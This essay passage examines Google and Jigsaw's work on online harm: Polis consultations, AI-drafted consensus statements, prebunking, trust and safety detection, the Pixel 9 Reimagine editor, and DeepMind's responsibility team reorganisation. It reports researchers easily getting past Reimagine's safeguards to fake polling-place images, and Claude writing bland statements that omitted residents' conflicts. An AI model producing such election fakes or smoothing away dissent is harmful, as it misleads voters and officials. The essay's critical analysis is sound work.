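Connor, writing in the *Journal of Linguistic Anthropology*, makes a more fundamental criticism. She argues that Polis and LLMs together can create "illusions of consensus". In an older view of democracy, people reach consensus by discussing a problem with each other, whereas Polis calculates it from people's separate judgments of statements. Connor describes a Dutch civic group that stopped using Polis after one experiment. The group's leader, Rogier de la Rive Box, could see no connection between the statements Polis had identified as the consensus.

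Colin Megill, one of Polis's founders, partly answers this by pointing out that most people on social media read and never write, so a small minority produces most of what everyone sees. Voting takes far less effort than writing and lets the others take part. That is a good argument for using Polis to find out what people think. But Green's claim was about conversation, and the argument supports that less well, because people in Bowling Green could not ask a neighbour why they had voted no.

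Connor's worry about LLMs comes from an experiment that Polis's developers ran on the 2018 Bowling Green data. They asked Anthropic's Claude to write new statements likely to win agreement. One was that despite some disagreements "we all want a safe, supportive, and thriving community". Residents' own most popular statements were much more pointed and included conflicts that Claude had left out. One was a complaint that developers who stood to profit were "calling the shots", and another was a call for officials with connections to a project to abstain from voting on it. Polis's developers never showed Claude's statements to residents, so nobody knows whether people would have accepted them.

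This criticism applies only partly to the 2025 consultation, in which residents voted on each other's statements and Gemini summarised them afterwards. The summaries are bland, but anyone can read the original ideas. The criticism applies more to We the People, where participants voted on propositions that AI had generated from their conversations, according to Jigsaw's *Scaling Traditional Focus Groups to the Size of the Nation with AI*. An AI that writes the propositions can make agreement more likely by making them vaguer.

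Jigsaw had conceded some of this before Connor's article appeared. Beacock and Saltz (2025) worked with 22 professional facilitators for *Facilitation in the AI Era*, which distinguishes gathering ideas from making a decision together. They class large digital conversations as gathering ideas, and note that these conversations are weaker without a commitment to influence decisions. A decision that involves trade-offs needs active discussion, time to learn and a representative group. By this standard, Bowling Green's consultation was a good way to collect ideas and see which were popular, and it left the difficult choices to officials. Jigsaw's guide to the project repeatedly calls it a "deliberation", a term that implies more than collecting ideas and measuring their popularity.

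### Translating between worldviews

Green has another idea, "social language translation", that is better suited to real disagreements. She told PBS that Google Translate lets people talk without a common language, but that most conflict arises because people don't share a worldview. Neither side understands the other's perspective or can explain its own in a way that makes sense to the other. An LLM might restate one person's view in terms of values the other person holds.

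As an example, she cited research by academics Jigsaw supports, but gave no results. Their university appears in the programme's transcript as the "University of Bingham", probably a garbled name. She may have meant Brigham Young University in Utah, though the transcript is not enough to confirm this. Researchers there have tested an AI assistant that suggests more considerate wording to people arguing about gun control.

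Better translation would help where people have misunderstood each other, but some conflicts would remain. Green described Warren County farmers who worry about the irreversible decision to let someone build on their land. A farmer and a developer may understand each other perfectly and still want to use the land differently.

The best evidence that AI can help people who disagree comes from a British experiment on subjects such as immigration, climate change and universal childcare. The experiment was separate from Jigsaw's projects, but Google's DeepMind laboratory built the system it used, the Habermas Machine. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics* summarises the study, in which 5,734 participants held discussions in small groups. Each person wrote down an opinion, and the AI drafted several statements meant to express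 the view of the whole group. Members ranked the drafts and criticised the winner. The AI then wrote revised versions, and the group ranked those and chose one.

Unlike We the People, this experiment included comparisons. Participants preferred the AI's statements to human-written ones in 56 per cent of cases, a modest advantage. Disagreement fell in groups that used the AI but not in groups that talked without a mediator. The researchers found the same pattern in a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, selected to reflect the British population.

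These results support Green's hope more directly than those from Bowling Green, because participants discussed divisive subjects and could object to what the AI wrote. But they worked in small groups, so the study does not show that thousands of people could do the same in one conversation. Participants judged the AI's statements to be clearer than human ones and better at presenting the majority's position, but the statements were no better at including the minority's.

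## Trust and safety work and Google's responsibilities

Trust and safety teams do most of Google's work on online harm, and public consultations are a small part of it. Green told TechStuff that the big technology companies have "massive trust and safety machinery", which searches something like a trillion pieces of content for known harms, from child sexual abuse imagery to scams. She said Jigsaw instead looks for problems that get less attention, builds something that might help, and provides what she calls "a public commentary".

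The host suggested that Jigsaw was "red teaming" the whole industry, meaning that it attacks systems to find their weaknesses. Green agreed and added that Jigsaw aims to fix what it finds. She said many internal teams also test products this way but "just don't come and talk to you about it." Outsiders can't judge these tests without hearing about them, though she may be right that they happen.

Green also said that conversational AI had changed the pace at which "all of the tech companies", a group that includes Google, release and revise products. In her view, the near-term gain is very clear, while the long-term pain is perhaps "less in focus". Jigsaw exists partly to examine that pain, but nothing in her account suggests that it can hold a product back.

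The host asked what happens when Jigsaw raises something Google would rather not discuss. Green answered that a separate brand helps, because Google isn't much bothered if a project fails and can take full credit if it succeeds. She concluded that it is "in Google's long term interest" to have a group that looks at what may go wrong and makes progress on it.

This is a plausible reason for Google to keep Jigsaw, but it applies best to projects that make Google look good, like the one in Bowling Green. If Jigsaw found that a Google product was misleading people, there would be little credit to take, so the arrangement gives Jigsaw a weak incentive to look. The host also asked about cuts and buyouts, which Green did not address.

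### How generative AI changes the work

Platforms rely heavily on matching to detect the worst known material. Once someone has confirmed that an image shows child sexual abuse, software turns it into a short code called a perceptual hash, which stays nearly the same if the image is resized or slightly altered. Platforms share lists of these codes and compare new uploads with them.

Matching has worked because the same images are shared again and again. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that several hundred thousand images have circulated repeatedly. Platforms also match terrorist material, using a shared database that in early 2024 held over 2.3 million hashes, covering 408,000 distinct images, videos and texts.

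A newly generated image has no match on any list. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which collects reports of abuse material in the United States, first received a million reports in a single day in 2023. One viral meme caused the surge, and the centre coped only because software could group the reports automatically. A million different generated images would be much harder to group.

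Scams and harassment vary too much for matching alone to catch them, so platforms also use classifiers, which are models, such as Perspective, that estimate whether content or an account is harmful. Classifiers can catch new material, but they make mistakes. Even one that wrongly flagged only one harmless item in 100,000 would make about ten million mistakes at Green's figure of a trillion items.

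Kelley and colleagues held a six-hour workshop on each of five subjects: child safety, elections, hate and harassment, scams, and violent extremism. The 43 participants came from civil society, industry and universities. Participants in all five workshops thought generative AI helps both attackers and defenders. Attackers can use it to produce propaganda, deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) and other harmful material faster, in larger amounts and with less skill. Defenders hoped to use it to find such material, conduct investigations, support users and make moderators' work less distressing. They also wanted it to write persuasive replies to extremist and false claims, much as DebunkBot did.

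Attackers were already benefiting from generative AI, but most of the benefits to defenders were still only hoped for. Four of the five authors work at Google, which also hosted the workshops. Participants knew this, which might have softened their comments about the company but probably had less effect on their comments about scammers. The last workshop was in January 2025, and models have improved so much since then that both attackers and defenders can now do more than the participants had seen.

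Google was already trying one of the defensive uses before the workshops began. Storey (2023), in *Our ongoing work to fight misinformation online*, described a prototype that uses LLMs to build a detector for a particular kind of abuse in days instead of weeks or months. The detector sends what it finds to Google's enforcement teams. Speed matters most for new kinds of abuse, which have no list of known material. Storey, a senior director of trust and safety at Google, called the early results impressive but gave no figures.

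### Prebunking and the move "from defense to offense"

Platforms usually find and remove material after someone has posted it. At the 2022 Fighting Misinformation Online conference, Green said, "We need to move from defense to offense." The Post Millennial, a conservative news site, reported the remark with hostility in *Google Exec* and quoted only that sentence. It also described Info Interventions, a website where Google and Jigsaw presented four approaches to online harm, and these give a good idea of what she probably meant.

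Four approaches try to influence what people do next without deleting posts. One reminds people to think about whether a post is accurate, and another tells writers that their comment may hurt someone. The other two are the Redirect Method and prebunking.

Prebunking means warning people about a false claim or manipulation technique before they meet it. Psychologists compare its three steps to vaccination. The first is to warn people that someone may try to mislead them. The second is to show them a weakened example that illustrates the trick but is unlikely to persuade anyone. The third is to refute the example by explaining how the trick works, so that people can recognise it elsewhere.

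Jon Roozenbeek of the University of Cambridge, Beth Goldberg of Jigsaw and their colleagues tested this on YouTube in a study published by *Science Advances* in 2022. They showed American users short videos in the advertising slot. One covered emotionally manipulative language, and another covered false dichotomies, which present two options as if they were the only ones. The second video's weakened example was a Star Wars character saying that anyone who is not with him is his enemy.

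Within a day, YouTube asked some of the people who had watched a video a question that tested whether they could recognise the technique, and asked the same question of people who hadn't seen the video. The study included 22,632 people, and the videos improved recognition by about 5 per cent on average.

That is a small effect, but advertisements can reach millions of people cheaply. The bigger limitation is that the YouTube test measured whether people could recognise a trick in a question the next day, which is easier than noticing one in a real argument a month later. It did not measure whether they later believed or shared fewer false claims.

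Teaching people about techniques has a clear advantage now that AI can write endless new false claims, because techniques change much less than claims do. But it may not help much against a chatbot that persuades by making many factual claims, as the most effective ones in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments did. Learning to distrust emotional language would give a viewer no particular reason to distrust a calm list of invented statistics.

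People can still share whatever they like under these four approaches, so The Post Millennial was wrong to object that Info Interventions is an attempt "to control the kinds of ideas that people can share". A better objection, which resembles Will McCants's worry about the Redirect Method, is that even without removing posts, a company with Google's reach can influence public opinion by choosing which ideas to warn people about.

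The site also reported on old tweets by Green that Jack Posobiec of Human Events, another conservative outlet, had found. In one from 2017, she quoted an academic's remark that one person's activism, education or journalism "is another person's propaganda". The remark is fair, because someone has to decide which messages deserve a warning, and people will disagree about the choice for political reasons. This objection applies less to prebunking a technique than to prebunking a claim, because every political side uses techniques such as false dichotomies. But whoever makes the video still chooses the examples, and true reports can also be emotional.

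Google also pays other people to make some of these judgements. It chooses whom to fund, and the fact-checkers decide what is false. On the day of Green's remark, Google announced a $13.2 million grant to the International Fact-Checking Network, which supports 135 organisations in 65 countries.

### The Pixel 9's photo editor

Google's ordinary products reach far more people than Jigsaw's projects, so Google's decisions about those products probably matter more. Green does not make those decisions, and the criticisms of them below apply to Google rather than to her.

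In August 2024 Google released the Pixel 9, a phone with a photo-editing feature called Reimagine. The user swipes over part of a photo and types what should appear there, and the phone alters the picture within seconds. Naaman and Mantzarlis (2024), in *We Don't Need Google to Help "Reimagine" Election Misinformation*, called the phone a deepfake machine and asked Google to consider pausing the feature until after that year's US election results were certified. Both had worked at Google, Mantzarlis in trust and safety.

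They easily got around the feature's safeguards. They edited a photograph of a real polling place in New York to show ballots scattered on the ground in one version and flames and toxic-looking sludge at the entrance in another. Google had signed an industry agreement to help prevent election deepfakes, and its main generative AI tools were refusing to answer questions about elections at the time. It is hard to see why Google's chatbot should avoid naming a candidate when a Google phone can add flames to a photograph of a polling place.

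People have been able to fake photographs with Photoshop for decades, but Naaman and Mantzarlis argue that Reimagine makes it much easier and quicker. In 2020, most of the popular images in the voter-fraud campaign on Twitter peaked within three hours of first appearing, which left fact-checkers very little time. A person standing outside a polling place could now take a picture, alter it and post it within minutes.

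They also point out that these fakes are harder to check. Fact-checkers often compare the street signs, landmarks and weather in a picture with maps, satellite images and weather records. A reimagined photograph passes those tests because someone took it at that place on that day, and only the fire is false. Election offices and the police could receive large numbers of convincing reports that they cannot verify but may have to act on.

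Naaman and Mantzarlis wanted stricter filters, a visible label on every altered image, and digital signatures to help people show that a photograph was unaltered. They also suggested blocking the feature around polling places, schools, police stations and places of worship. That would work only if the block depended on where the user took the photograph, since anyone could leave the area before editing it. A visible label seems the most useful of these ideas, because it is harder to remove than hidden data and stays with a picture when someone forwards it.

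Google had answered similar criticism from The Verge, a technology news site, the month before. It said it designs these tools to follow users' instructions, has rules and safeguards against abuse, and would keep improving them. This is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why the feature had to come out just before an election.

Naaman and Mantzarlis warned about what might happen but gave no example of anyone using Reimagine to deceive voters. Kelley and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that generative AI's harm to elections has so far been subtler than people expected, so the warning about 2024 may have been too gloomy. The point about verification still holds and applies to any phone with a similar editor.

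### The AI responsibility team

Responsible AI teams start work earlier than trust and safety teams and work on the models themselves. They test what a model can do and try to make it safer before people use it. In April 2024 Google moved some of these teams from its research division into DeepMind, its main AI laboratory. Google explained in *Building for our AI future* that this would bring them "closer to where the models are built and scaled".

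In August 2026 Google decided to move DeepMind's AI responsibility team, about 90 people, into global affairs, the part of Google that runs lobbying and public policy. Erin Woo of the Wall Street Journal, who had seen the internal email, reported the decision, and Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026) summarises her report. The team tests Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It also studies how chatbots affect their users psychologically, which is close to Green's interest in why people trust chatbots.

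Staff told managers that the move would make them less independent and narrow their view of what the teams building Gemini were doing. Some asked to stay in DeepMind, but Google refused. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) adds that staff feared they would be less able to spot risks and cybersecurity threats in new models. It dates the wider reorganisation to early September. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports much the same fears.

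Separating testers from builders has some merit, since people who work under the head of a model project may feel pressure to approve its launch. But global affairs also has reason to prefer good news, because part of its job is to persuade governments that Google is acting responsibly. The worry about access is harder to answer, because if being near the model builders helped responsible AI teams in 2024, moving this team away should make its work harder, even if it was not one of the teams that moved then.

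The move came during a larger change at DeepMind. Demis Hassabis had stepped down as chief executive, and Google had not replaced him. Three engineers told Fortune (2026) that the laboratory was losing some of its independence to Google's headquarters in California, though one called it a "small step" in an existing trend. A Google spokesperson said Hassabis was taking on an expanded role in science and long-term strategy.

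That answer is about Hassabis and does not address the responsibility team's complaints. In its report on AI responsibility, Google (2026) promises to keep working with governments, academics and civil society to set standards, but this does not address what its own testers can see either. The staff's fears are still predictions. They would look well founded if the team began to see new models later than before, or if its warnings stopped affecting when Google releases new models.
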